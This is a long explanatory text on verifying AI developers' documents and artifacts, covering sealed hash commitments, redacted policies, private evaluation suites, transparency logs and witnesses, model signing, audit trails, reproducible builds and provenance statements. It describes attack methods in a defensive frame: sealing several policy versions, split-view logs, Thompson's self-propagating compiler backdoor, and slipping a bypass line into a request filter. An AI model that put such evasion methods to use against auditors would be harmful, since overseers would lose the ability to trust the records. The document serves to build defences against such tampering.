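Checking a digest in the auditor's manifest requires a copy of the artifact, which owners often have good reasons not to share. Weights are expensive to train and easy to copy. A safety policy may describe how the developer detects attackers, and a system prompt may describe an unannounced product.

Test questions have to stay secret because models can learn them in training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that this had happened with about half of 31 models. The owners of *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of very hard mathematics problems, therefore publish none of them, and developers have to submit their models to a controlled testing service. But everyone else then has to trust the organizer to check the problems, run the test and report the scores, as *P4Bench* (Zhao,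 Zhang and colleagues) points out.

An owner can keep a document secret and still let others check later that it hasn't changed. To do this, the owner publishes a sealed digest, which is a digest computed from the content and a secret random value.

### Sealing and revealing

Suppose Policy 3 has a confidential paragraph: "We suspend an account after 40 flagged requests in one day." An attacker who knew this would stop at 39. The developer wants to keep the number secret but be able to prove later that it was 40 in March.

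The sealed digest is

*C* = H(*r* || *m*)

Here H is SHA-256, *m* is the exact text of the paragraph, *r* is a random value of 256 bits, and the two bars mean that *m* follows *r* in the input. The developer and a regulator use it in four steps:

1. Sealing: the developer generates *r*, computes *C* and has the auditor print *C* in the March report.
2. Storing: the developer keeps *r* and *m* secret, and keeps *m* exactly as it was, byte for byte.
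3. Revealing: when the regulator asks for the paragraph, the developer hands over both *r* and *m*.
4. Checking: the regulator computes H(*r* || *m*) and compares the result with the *C* in the report.

The method depends on the sealed digest being both binding and hiding. It is binding if the developer can't find a different text, with any random value, that gives the same *C*. Binding follows from collision resistance, as *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) notes, and it prevents the developer from later claiming that the limit was 400. The digest is hiding if people who see only *C* learn nothing about the text. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) points out that collision resistance alone doesn't guarantee hiding, because a collision-resistant function could still leak part of its input.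 The paper makes the usual extra assumption that SHA-256 behaves like a random function.

Everyone also has to agree on the length of *r* beforehand. Suppose *m* were the number 40 and *r* ended with the digit 1. If *r* could have any length, the developer could later present *r* without its last digit and claim that *m* was 140. The input to the hash function, and therefore *C*, would be the same.

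### Guessing the content

If the developer left out *r* and published H(*m*), an attacker could find the limit by guessing. The attacker may know the wording from an older policy and expect a limit between 1 and 1,000. A laptop can hash all 1,000 versions of the sentence in less than a second, and only the version with 40 will match. Michael DeBono recovered the title behind Charles Hoskinson's digest in the same way, although a title is much harder to guess than a number.

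With a random 256-bit *r*, the attacker has to guess the limit and *r* together, trying up to 1,000 × 2^256 combinations. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't identify the limit, because about 630 of the 1,000 limits would have some *r* that gives the same *C*.

A weights file is too long and irregular to guess, so a plain digest doesn't expose the weights. But it does let outsiders see when two artifacts are identical. If a developer published a plain digest of its secret prompt every week, competitors would know which weeks the prompt changed and when the developer went back to an old one. Using a new *r* each week hides this too.

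Short fields need more care when hashed. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) published a record of how they used a language model in *Inspectable AI for Science*, with hashes in place of the transcripts and timestamps. If someone hashed a timestamp with no secret random value added, a reader could recover it by trying every second of the year, about 31.5 million possibilities.

Some uses of hashing don't allow a secret *r*. In *Hashmarks*, a 2023 proposal for testing models on sensitive topics, experts publish hashes of the correct answers. Developers then hash their model's answers and look for matches. To do this, they need to know everything that went into the hash except the answer, so the correct answers stay secret only if they are hard to guess.

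### A redacted policy

A policy usually mixes paragraphs that the public can read with paragraphs that it can't. The developer can seal each paragraph separately, with its own random value, and combine the sealed digests in a hash tree:

```
C1 = H(r1 || 1 || paragraph 1)
C2 = H(r2 || 2 || paragraph 2)
C3 = H(r3 || 3 || paragraph 3)
C4 = H(r4 || 4 || paragraph 4)

root = top of the hash tree over C1, C2, C3, C4
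```

The auditor prints the root in March, and the developer publishes this version of the policy:

| Paragraph | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| 1. Which models need testing | The text and r1 |
| 2. The pass mark | The text and r2 |
| 3. When to suspend an account | C3 only |
| 4. Where the weights are stored | C4 only |

A reader can hash the first two paragraphs, add C3 and C4, and compute the root. If the root matches the auditor's, the public paragraphs are unchanged and the redacted version accounts for every paragraph of the original.

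In September a regulator asks about account suspensions. The developer sends the text of paragraph 3 and r3, and the regulator checks that they give C3. The regulator then knows that this text was the third paragraph of the policy in March, but has learned nothing about where the weights are stored. If the developer had used one random value for the whole policy, the regulator could now check guesses at the text of paragraph 4.

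*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a technical standard that applies this method to companies' registers of their AI systems. Each field, such as the regions where a company processes data, gets its own random value. The hash also includes the field's name, just as it included the paragraph number above, so that nobody can pass off one field as another. In Reilly's example, a customer asks where a company processes its data, and the company answers by revealing two of the ten sealed fields.

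The company signs each such answer together with the recipient's name, which Reilly says makes leaks traceable. This works only against careless recipients. Others need only the text and its random value to check the text, so a recipient can pass on just those and leave out the signed wrapper containing their name.

A genuine paragraph can also mislead. A regulator who read only paragraph 3 would not know if paragraph 4 contained an exception for business customers. But the regulator can see that paragraph 4 exists and ask for it.

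### A private evaluation suite

The institute behind Suite 2 can seal its 400 requests and its scoring code before it receives a model. If the developer later suspects that the institute dropped requests the model had handled well, the two can give the suite to a referee, who checks it against the sealed digests.

*Know2Guess* (2026), a test of whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge, did something similar with ordinary digests. Its researchers hashed the questions, prompts, grading program and analysis code before scoring any test answers. They accepted a file of results only if the digest of its questions matched. They published the whole test afterwards, so they did not need secret random values.

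Sealing the questions doesn't keep them secret during the test, because an evaluator who uses a company's API sends the questions to the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which Google and several partners avoided this by running a Gemini model on confidential questions inside protected hardware, so Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights.

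Published answers can leak questions too. The project described in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored only a hash of each confidential question. But its models restated the questions while reasoning about them, and a check before publication found 5,669 fragments that matched the questions in 198 files of answers.

Outsiders may also want evidence that the secret questions are good. NIST suggests sharing a representative subset and keeping the rest hidden, but an institute that picks the subset itself can leave out its worst questions. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry to prevent this. The owner seals each question separately and registers the list with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers produces a value that determines which questions the owner must reveal. Nobody knew that value when the owner sealed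 the list, so the owner could not arrange for bad questions to avoid selection. NoCherry requires a separate file for each question because nobody can check part of a file against a digest of the whole.

If the owner reveals a share *p* of the questions and *k* of them are flawed, the chance that the sample misses every flawed one is about (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 1,000 questions, 10 of them flawed, and a tenth revealed, this is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. If only one question were flawed, the sample would miss it 90 percent of the time. The method is therefore likely to catch widespread problems but miss rare ones. It also uses up the suite, since seven audits would reveal about half the questions.

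The software can seal 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop, but nobody had used the current version in a real evaluation when the paper appeared in November 2026.

### Two mathematics challenges

In July 2026, Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project on formulas for mathematical constants, invited people to prove a list of formulas with AI. It asked entrants not to publish complete solutions before August 1. The organizers promised credit for new proofs in order of submission, so entrants needed evidence of when they had finished. The project's website published a table of each entrant's name, the SHA-256 digest of their submission and the time it arrived. Once an entrant publishes a proof, anyone can hash the file and look for the digest in the table. Readers still have to trust the website's times. The table also shows that the last entry arrived almost three minutes after the deadline.

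The organizers of First Proof, an earlier challenge with ten research problems, encrypted their own solutions instead. Scientific American reported that they posted the encrypted proofs in advance and scheduled their decryption for just before midnight on February 13, 2026. An encrypted file is much longer than a digest, but readers who have the file need only the key to recover the content. With a sealed digest, they depend on the owner to keep a copy of the document.

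### Sealing several versions

A dishonest developer can seal three versions of Policy 3 before a test, with pass marks of 90, 95 and 98 percent. If the model scores 97 percent, the developer reveals the version with 95, and if it scores 93, the version with 90. The regulator's check succeeds in both cases because the developer did write that version before the test.

The trick also works against random sampling. The owner of the suite with 10 flawed questions can seal it five times with different random values, wait for the five resulting samples and present the one that reveals the fewest flaws. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that this raises the chance of hiding every flaw from 35 to 88 percent.

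The remedy is a public numbered list with one sealed digest per number. If the developer has to announce "Policy 3, version 1" and its digest before the test, two further versions would need their own entries, and readers could ask to see them. NoCherry's servers enforce this by refusing a second list under the same name and number. The owner could still register under another name or with a new signing key, so Karamuk and colleagues rely on the organizers to admit only identified institutions.

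Several entries from one person don't prove cheating. One entrant in the Ramanujan challenge has 26 digests in the table, which may be solutions to different problems or corrected versions. Because the list is public, the judges can ask the entrant about them. Entrants can also select among their attempts before publishing anything. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. Digests of the chosen attempts would not have shown how many others there were.

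### Refusing to reveal, and losing the random value

Publishing a document's digest doesn't force its owner to reveal the document. In *Sealed predictions*, George posted the SHA-1 digest of a prediction on the forum LessWrong and planned to write about it later, but didn't give its subject or a date for revealing it. An author who does this can reveal only the predictions that come true.

People who rely on sealed digests can agree that the content will be revealed on a set date or after an event, such as the release of equally capable public models. They can also agree that failing to reveal it counts as a failure. In NoCherry, a selected question that the owner doesn't reveal counts against the suite, which also catches an owner who sealed placeholders for unwritten questions.

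Escrow is stronger, because a third party then holds *r* and *m* and can release them without the owner's help. The escrow holder should check them against *C* on arrival, because the owner could deposit the wrong file. Every extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. To reduce that risk, the owner can give an encrypted copy to one institution and the key to another, so that neither can read the document alone.

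An owner who loses *r* can't prove that a document is the one they committed to, even with a perfect copy, and outsiders can't tell this from a refusal. Backups and escrow help. NoCherry's software computes all the random values for a suite from one secret, so the owner has only one thing to back up, but anyone who steals it can start guessing at every question.

Under Reilly's proposal, a company legally required to erase information deletes the text and its random value, and records that it has done so. The sealed digest stays in the register, and the rest of the register still passes its checks. A company could use the same procedure to erase an embarrassing paragraph, and the register would then show only that the paragraph had existed and when the company erased it.

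### Keeping an unredacted copy

A company can also publish a redacted policy, keep the original in its files and show it to a regulator on request. This needs no cryptography, and some laws already require it. The regulator can compare the file with backups and emails and question the employees who wrote it. Forging all of that evidence consistently would be difficult.

But all of it comes from the company's own records. If an employee changed 40 to 400 in the archived file and the backups have expired, the regulator may not be able to tell. If the March report included a sealed digest of the file, one calculation would expose the change. The company still has to keep the original, so a sealed digest doesn't replace ordinary record-keeping.

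The addition is most useful to people who can't search the company's files, such as customers and outside researchers. It also helps an honest developer. If critics say the developer wrote the suspension rule only after an attack in May, the developer can reveal the paragraph and show that the rule was in the policy in March.

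## Public logs that make later changes visible

The sealed digest of Policy 3 was useful because an independent auditor had printed it in a dated report that everyone could read. Most documents have no such report. If the developer posts a digest on its own website, readers can check a file against it, but they don't know who put it there, when it first appeared, or whether a regulator who visited the page saw the same digest. Digital signatures identify the issuer, and trusted timestamps help establish the date. To check that everyone has seen the same digest, people need a transparency log, which is a public record where entries can only be added and any change to past entries can be detected.

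### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature uses two related keys, a private key that the developer keeps secret and a public key that the developer publishes. To sign Policy 3, the developer's software computes the file's digest and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, but anyone who steals it can sign anything in the developer's name.

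CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes three kinds of claim that a company can sign about a model: that it has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some other property, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is true. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide which signers to trust, and they trust a signer less after a false claim. Someone has to discover the false claim first, but the signer then can't easily deny having made it.

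To get a trusted timestamp, the developer sends a digest of a file to an outside service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. If the service is honest, the file existed by that time. The file may be much older, though, and the developer may never have adopted it as policy.

Suppose the developer writes two versions of Policy 3, with pass marks of 90 and 95 percent, and signs and timestamps both on March 5. It gives the first to an auditor and the second to a regulator. Both versions have valid signatures and timestamps, so each recipient's checks succeed. If the auditor and regulator compared their copies, they would have signed proof that the developer had issued both versions, but neither has a reason to compare.

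### How a transparency log works

Website security had a similar problem. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement of which public key belongs to the bank's website. Organizations called certification authorities issue these certificates. If one issues a false certificate, an attacker can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never see the certificate. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that engineers created Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates, after hackers broke into the authority DigiNotar in 2011. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the first specification in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Laurie, Messeri and Stradling revised it in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and noted that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

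In the invented example, an independent operator could run a log for the documents in the auditor's report. Each entry would link a name to a digest:

| Entry | Date | Name | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 3 | Assistant 4 | 41d09c... |
| 1 | March 3 | Prompt 7 | 07fa61... |
| 2 | March 4 | Suite 2 | d7730b... |
| 3 | March 5 | Policy 3 | a09d52... |
| 4 | April 14 | Assistant 4 | 8e02b7... |
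| 5 | May 6 | Prompt 7 | 3cd915... |
| 6 | May 27 | Policy 3 | f64a08... |

The log works in five steps:

1. Entry: the developer submits a record. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the record within a fixed period.
2. Root: the log combines all its entries, in order, into a hash tree with a single root digest.
3. Signed tree head: the log signs the root together with the time and the number of entries.
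4. Proof of inclusion: on request, the log proves that a particular record is in the tree.
5. Proof of extension: on request, the log proves that its current tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

In the calculation below, L0 to L6 are the digests of the seven entries, and H is SHA-256 with the same markers as before:

```
March root   M = H(1, H(1, L0, L1), H(1, L2, L3))

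new entries  N = H(1, H(1, L4, L5), L6)

June root    J = H(1, M, N)
```

A proof of inclusion works as it did for the auditor's four files. To prove that Policy 3's March record is in the June log, the operator sends the sibling digests L2, H(1, L0, L1) and N, and the reader checks that hashing L3 with them in turn gives J. Twenty digests are enough for a million entries, and 30 digests (960 bytes) are enough for a billion.

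The proof of extension lets a regulator check that earlier entries have not changed. Suppose a regulator saved the signed tree head with root M in March. In June, the operator sends the new tree head, with root J, and the digest N. The regulator computes H(1, M, N) and gets J, so the four March entries are still in the log, unchanged. If the operator had altered the March record of Policy 3, the first four entries would no longer hash to M, and the operator could pass the check only by finding a collision in SHA-256.

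This proof takes one digest because the old log had four entries, which is a power of two. Going from three entries to seven would take four digests, since the regulator would first have to rebuild the old root from smaller pieces. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 digests.

Somebody also has to read the entries, because a Certificate Transparency log accepts any certificate issued by a recognized authority, even a false one. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* explains that a browser can check the proofs for the certificates it receives, while a monitor looks through the log for entries that shouldn't be there. MIT, for example, could watch for certificates issued for its own web addresses. A monitor also downloads every new entry and checks that the entries together produce the signed root.

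### Keeping the readable names

With this log, people can keep using the name "Policy 3". A reader in June sees two entries under that name and knows that the text changed on or shortly before May 27. The auditor's report can cite "Policy 3, log entry 3", which is short enough to use in a sentence and identifies one digest.

Google runs such a log, the Go Checksum Database, for software written in the programming language Go. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains that it records the name, version and hash of every package version that Google's download service has handled. The standard download command checks a proof that each package is in the log, and package authors don't have to sign anything or manage keys. If GitHub Actions had used such a log, the attacker who moved the tag v35 to malicious code would have had to log a second hash for v35, and users' software could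 have rejected it.

A proof of inclusion doesn't show that an entry is the latest one for its name. In June, the developer could still give a customer the March text of Policy 3 with a valid proof. To check for a newer entry, the customer or a monitor acting for them has to download and search the whole log. This is practical for a small log of policies but slow for one with billions of certificates. Valsorda and others are working on an index that would come with its own proofs, and in December 2025 Valsorda expected it to be ready for general use before the end of 2026.

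Since nobody can delete an entry, publishers have to be careful about what they put in one. Valsorda built a log that links email addresses to encryption keys. Publishing the addresses would have exposed users to spam, and publishing plain hashes would have let people find the addresses by guessing. He used a verifiable random function instead, which works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Anyone can check the result with a proof from the key holder. An AI developer could do the same with the name of an unannounced model, and could log a sealed digest instead of a plain one if the document is confidential.

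Valsorda also logged hashes of the encryption keys, so that nobody could place an offensive message in the permanent record by disguising it as a key. The log's operator then has to save each original before logging its hash, because losing the original, like losing a random value, looks the same as refusing to reveal it.

### When a log has two histories

An operator can run two versions of a log. The regulator's version records Policy 3 with a pass mark of 95 percent, and the auditor's records it with 90 percent. Each version has its own tree and signed tree heads, and each grows without altering old entries, so the regulator and the auditor can check proofs all year without noticing anything wrong. This is a split-view attack. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency's checks can't rule it out, so users still have to trust the log's operator.

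The attack fails if the two readers compare tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove misconduct, and the operator can't deny having signed them. Most readers will never be in contact, so engineers have looked for ways to automate the comparison. A-SIT, an Austrian center for information security, lists several, including blockchains, witnesses, and software that passes tree heads between readers.

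A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest tree head it has seen from each log. When a log produces a new tree head, the witness asks for a proof that it extends the old one, and countersigns if the proof is valid. Readers' software then accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have countersigned it. This takes little work, because the witness stores one tree head per log and checks one short proof at a time. It doesn't look at the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the basic software inside a device. A witness can't tell whether the logged firmware is legitimate, so monitors still have to check.

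One countersignature is weak evidence against a split view. In a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, a contributor pointed out that a countersignature means only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. If the operator always sends one history to the regulator's witness and the other to the auditor's, both witnesses will sign even if they are honest.

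The number of signatures that readers require therefore matters. Suppose software accepts a tree head that any *q* of *n* witnesses have signed. Any two groups of *q* witnesses share at least 2*q* − *n* members. For software to accept two conflicting histories, those shared members would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|
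| 3 of 10 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 |

Under the three-of-ten rule, two separate groups of honest witnesses could sign different histories. Valsorda proposes that monitors collect signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight must include at least one member of any group of three.

When a log requires signatures from two of three witnesses, its operator needs only one colluding witness to create a split view, in which different people see different histories, though Valsorda writes that this would take a quorum. The operator sends one history to the first witness and another to the second, and the third signs both. Valsorda's own demonstration uses this two-of-three rule. Google, the privacy company Mullvad and Valsorda's organization, Geomys, each run one witness. Geomys also operates the log, so it could in principle create a split view without anyone's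 help. A log of AI policies would need witnesses independent of both the developer and the operator.

The operator can also hide recent entries by sending monitors a genuine but outdated tree head. Witnesses help with this too, because their countersignatures include the time. A monitor can reject a tree head whose latest countersignature is several days old.

Witness services were still at an early stage in 2026. Transparency.dev reported that 15 small purpose-built devices were running with custodians around the world, but a single team at Google was responsible for all of them. In April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and trial use and was still preparing one for production. A June copy of IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes the same situation at an independent operator.

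### Signed and logged AI models

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, combines signatures with a log. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it to AI models. A publisher logs in with an ordinary account, for example at Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The publisher signs the model's digest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor returns a proof of inclusion, which the publisher posts beside the model. The publisher never uses the key again, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal.

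Someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a malicious model, but doing so leaves an entry in the Rekor log under the publisher's name. A publisher who monitors the log will see the entry, but the log gives users little protection if the publisher doesn't monitor it.

Reading the files takes most of the time. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to hash and sign Llama 3.1 405B, whose files came to almost 2.3 terabytes. The signing and logging took 0.6 seconds of that. Inconvenience has been a bigger obstacle than speed. Hugging Face already let publishers sign their uploads with keys they managed themselves, but fewer than 2 percent of models had such signatures.

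In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models. A publisher makes a manifest with a digest for each file, including the weights, tokenizer and settings, and signs the whole manifest at once (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends the format because separate signatures could become inconsistent and would give users more to check.

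Under the standard, publishers may use Sigstore but can also sign with a company certificate or a bare key, without any public log. Users therefore can't tell from a "signed" label whether the publisher logged the signature.

NVIDIA is the largest adopter that CoSAI describes. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Under its instructions, users download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a checking program. All three files come from NVIDIA's service, so an intruder who controlled that service could perhaps replace them together, though a customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice. The procedure doesn't include checking a public log, so it wouldn't reveal whether NVIDIA had signed different files under the same name for different customers.

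Other adopters have been more tentative. IBM signs its Granite models under a named company identity but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* offers the signing tool as a technology preview. OpenSSF says it brought the format to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, but describes the work as a prototype. Google (2025) planned to extend signing to datasets and eventually to other records about a model.

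The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a related project, SCITT, that would let companies log signed statements about any product in their supply chain, in one required signature format. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues described it as early-stage and not yet suitable for production.

All these signing programs are for models that people can download. They don't cover the model specs, system prompts and safety frameworks that the leading developers publish in Git repositories or on their websites.

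A Git repository has some of the properties of a transparency log, since each commit ID depends on the previous one. But the owner can replace the entire history, and only people who saved an old commit ID could tell. The owner also chooses the dates in the commits. A website offers even less protection, because its owner can edit any page.

Logging these documents would take very little work. Versions 3.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have required five entries. The files are small, and hashing and signing each one would take about a second. The developer would have to automate the logging of prompts to avoid gaps like the one in xAI's uploads.

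### Audit trails inside a company

Ojewale and colleagues propose a record that covers decisions as well as files. Software adds an entry when engineers train, test or deploy a model, and managers add entries explaining their reasons when they approve a release or waive a rule. Each entry contains a SHA-256 digest of its own content together with the previous entry's digest. If someone edits an old approval, an auditor's program finds that its digest no longer matches. The researchers published a small working version as open-source software.

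The chain alone gives little protection against the company that holds it. The company could edit an approval from March and recompute every later digest in seconds. It could also delete the last ten entries of a plain chain, and the shorter chain would still pass, although Ojewale and colleagues say that their check would detect a shortened record.

They also suggest registering the chain with an outside timestamping or transparency service as a remedy. If the bank in their example sent its latest digest to a public log every night, it could rewrite without detection only the entries made since the previous night. The public would see one digest a day and learn nothing about customers or staff. An auditor would need access to the bank's copy of the trail to compare it with the logged digests.

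### Archives kept by outsiders

Outsiders can save what a developer publishes without its cooperation. Open Terms Archive collects AI providers' terms twice a day, and TOS Tracker records hashes of the documents it follows. ConductAtlas compares successive versions of companies' policy pages. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies.

An archive that visits a page every 12 hours has about a 50 percent chance of capturing a text that a company posts and withdraws six hours later. The archive also records only what the website sent to the archive's computers, and a company can send a different page to visitors from another country or to logged-in customers.

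Readers have to trust the archive too. If the people running an archive dislike a company, they could invent an embarrassing old version of a document and compute a correct hash of it. Matching text in two independent archives is much better evidence. An archive could also send its hashes to a transparency log each day, so that it couldn't later add a false capture for an earlier date.

Even a complete archive shows only what a company published, which may differ from what its employees were following. Anthropic's autonomy tests and Grok's system prompt both differed from the published texts at times, and an archive of those texts would not have shown the difference. To find out what was in force, an investigator needs internal records, such as the approvals in an audit trail, or a check on the running system.

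### Documents that nobody entered

The example log has seven entries, but it omits an eighth event. By June, the testing institute had also changed Suite 2 without logging the new version. Someone who looked up Suite 2 in June would find only the March entry and might conclude that the suite was unchanged. Every proof would still succeed, because the proofs cover only what was logged.

Certificate Transparency gives certificate authorities a strong commercial reason to log every certificate they issue, because browsers that enforce it show an error when a website's certificate isn't in a log. Similarly, the Go download command refuses a package without a valid proof.

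The same rule can work for AI documents that a developer wants others to rely on. A regulator could accept a test result only if the policy, the suite and the model's digest were in the log before the test began. A contract could say that a new usage policy takes effect only after the provider has logged it. A more lenient Policy 3 that the developer had never logged would then have no force.

A rule about reliance doesn't help with content the developer would rather hide. If an employee adds a secret instruction to Assistant 4's prompt, nobody outside is relying on that instruction, so the developer loses nothing by leaving it out of the log. The rule has to restrict the machine instead, so that it loads only prompts and weights already in the log. Ordinary servers run whatever their owner installs, so outsiders would need evidence from the hardware that the restriction was in place.

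Strict enforcement could also delay an urgent fix if the log were out of service. Certificate Transparency avoids most of this delay by letting browsers accept the log's signed promise to add an entry, but this leaves a gap before monitors can see the entry. A log with a 24-hour limit for adding entries may also serve a tree head up to 24 hours old, so a false certificate could be in use for 48 hours before anyone could find it. Browsers can require promises from more than one log, so an authority would need several dishonest operators to hide a certificate for longer.

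## Rebuilding software and rerunning evaluations from recorded inputs

A transparency log can hold the digests of a program's source code and of the program itself, but neither entry shows that the program came from that code. People write and review source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine instructions that servers run. Suppose the auditor read the source code of Assistant 4's request filter in March and found nothing wrong. An employee could add a line that lets certain users past the filter, compile the program and then delete the line. Both digests would be genuine, but the servers would be running a filter that included a line the auditor never saw.

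The auditor could recompile the source and compare the result with the developer's program. But with ordinary tools, the two often differ even when the developer is honest.

### Getting the same bytes twice

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, reports that timestamps are by far the most common obstacle, followed by the names of build folders.

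| What differs | Why the program's bytes change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The compiler writes the current date into the program | Use a date recorded with the source code |
| Folder | The program contains the name of the builder's folder | Build in a standard folder, or remove the name |
| Order | Two computers list the same files in a different order | Sort the files first |
| Tools | A newer compiler produces different instructions | Record and install the exact versions |

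Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages, records the build environment whenever it builds a package. Independent rebuilders recreate that environment, build the package again and compare their result with the one Debian distributes.

An attacker who breaks into Debian's build machine could add a back door without touching the source code. If five other organizations rebuild the package, the attacker has to break into their machines too, or their digests will differ from Debian's. Levsen, who works on Debian's rebuilding service, asked his audience whether they wanted to "put all your trust in me". He counted five or six such services for Debian and hopes they will eventually compare results through transparency logs.

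### How far Debian has got

In September 2013, 24 percent of packages were reproducible in Debian's first mass rebuild, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2 percent were reproducible for the next release on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing. The figure for RISC-V, a newer type of processor, was 91.6 percent.

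That month Debian also began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026), writing for the release team, announced that the team's software now stops a package from moving toward the next release if it is new and can't be reproduced, or if it was reproducible before and no longer is. Maintainers can ask for an exception, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

Gevers distinguishes the rebuilding service from an older stress test, which varies the build conditions to find hidden causes of differences between builds. In one snapshot of that test by Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, 95.4 percent of packages passed. The stress test helps programmers, but users need to know whether someone can reproduce the copy they installed.

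Software also gets harder to rebuild as it ages. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a store for free Android software, all of which F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. The researchers could still build 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those matched, so about 78 percent passed both steps. Most of the failed builds needed other software that was no longer available. An auditor who wants people to be able to rebuild the request filter in 2030 therefore has to archive the tools and libraries as well as their digests.

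### A compiler that hides its own back door

Rebuilders also have to trust their compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on this trust in a lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It works in three steps:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognizes the source code of the login program and adds a secret password when compiling it.
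2. The attacker makes the compiler recognize its own source code too, and add both tricks to any new compiler it builds.
3. The attacker compiles this version and then deletes the tricks from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the login program and the compiler now finds nothing wrong. But people use the old compiler to build the new one, so every new compiler inherits the tricks. If independent rebuilders all use this compiler, their digests will match even though the login program they built has a back door.

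The Debian Wiki refers developers to a reply by David Wheeler, whose doctoral dissertation sets out a method called diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler *K*, its source code *S*, and a second compiler *T* with a separate origin:

```
X = S compiled by T
Y = S compiled by X

compare Y with K
```

*X* and *K* contain different machine instructions because *T* has its own way of translating. But if both are faithful translations of *S*, they turn the same input into the same output. *K* came from compiling *S* with an earlier copy of itself, so *Y* should match *K* exactly. If *K* contains Thompson's tricks and *T* does not, *Y* will lack them and the comparison will fail.

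The method rests on several assumptions:

- *T* has no trick that affects how it compiles *S*. It can be slow, and it can even have back doors aimed at other programs.
- *T* understands *S* in the way its authors intended, and compiling *S* is reproducible. Otherwise *Y* and *K* may differ for harmless reasons.
- The tester knows how the authors built *K*, including the settings.
- The computer that runs the test and compares the files is honest.

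A match shows that *K* corresponds to *S*. Somebody still has to read *S*, because a back door in the source code would pass the test.

### Rebuilding what surrounds a model, and the model itself

Reproducible builds can cover the software that serves an AI model. The developer of Assistant 4 could give the auditor the source code for the request filter and the inference program, along with the exact versions of the build tools. The auditor could then rebuild both programs and put their digests in the manifest. If the code is secret, the auditor can do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the digests. Some inference programs compile some of their code at startup to suit the processor, so the auditor also has to hold that step constant or record its output.

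The weights are much harder to reproduce. In *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine that Alice publishes a model and says it came from certain code and data. Bob could confirm this by running the same code on the same data and getting the same weights. But because training involves random variation, Bob will usually get different weights even if Alice is telling the truth. Alice therefore can't prove that her data were clean even if they were, and Bob can't disprove her claim if it is false.

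Cost is the other obstacle. Huynh and Hardouin cite an estimate that retraining Meta's Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, would cost $5 million.

They also describe a partial check, in which the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If the developer misreported 100 of 1,000 stretches, a verifier who repeats 20 chosen at random has about an 88 percent chance of testing at least one of the 100. If the developer misreported only one, the chance is 2 percent. Because the verifier has to accept weights that are close but not identical, a small amount of undeclared data might go unnoticed even in a repeated stretch.

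### Provenance statements

When nobody can repeat the training, the next best evidence is a record made while it happened. A provenance statement is a signed statement of which inputs and process produced an artifact, tied to the artifact's digest. For Assistant 4 it might look like this:

```
ABOUT         weights of Assistant 4    sha256:41d09c...

PRODUCED BY   training cluster 2

FROM          starting weights          sha256:f93a07...
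              training code             sha256:b81e5f...
              training data             sha256:60c2da...
              software environment      sha256:1d74be...

SETTINGS      learning rate, batch size, random seed
TIME          January 8 to February 20

SIGNED        with the training cluster's key
```

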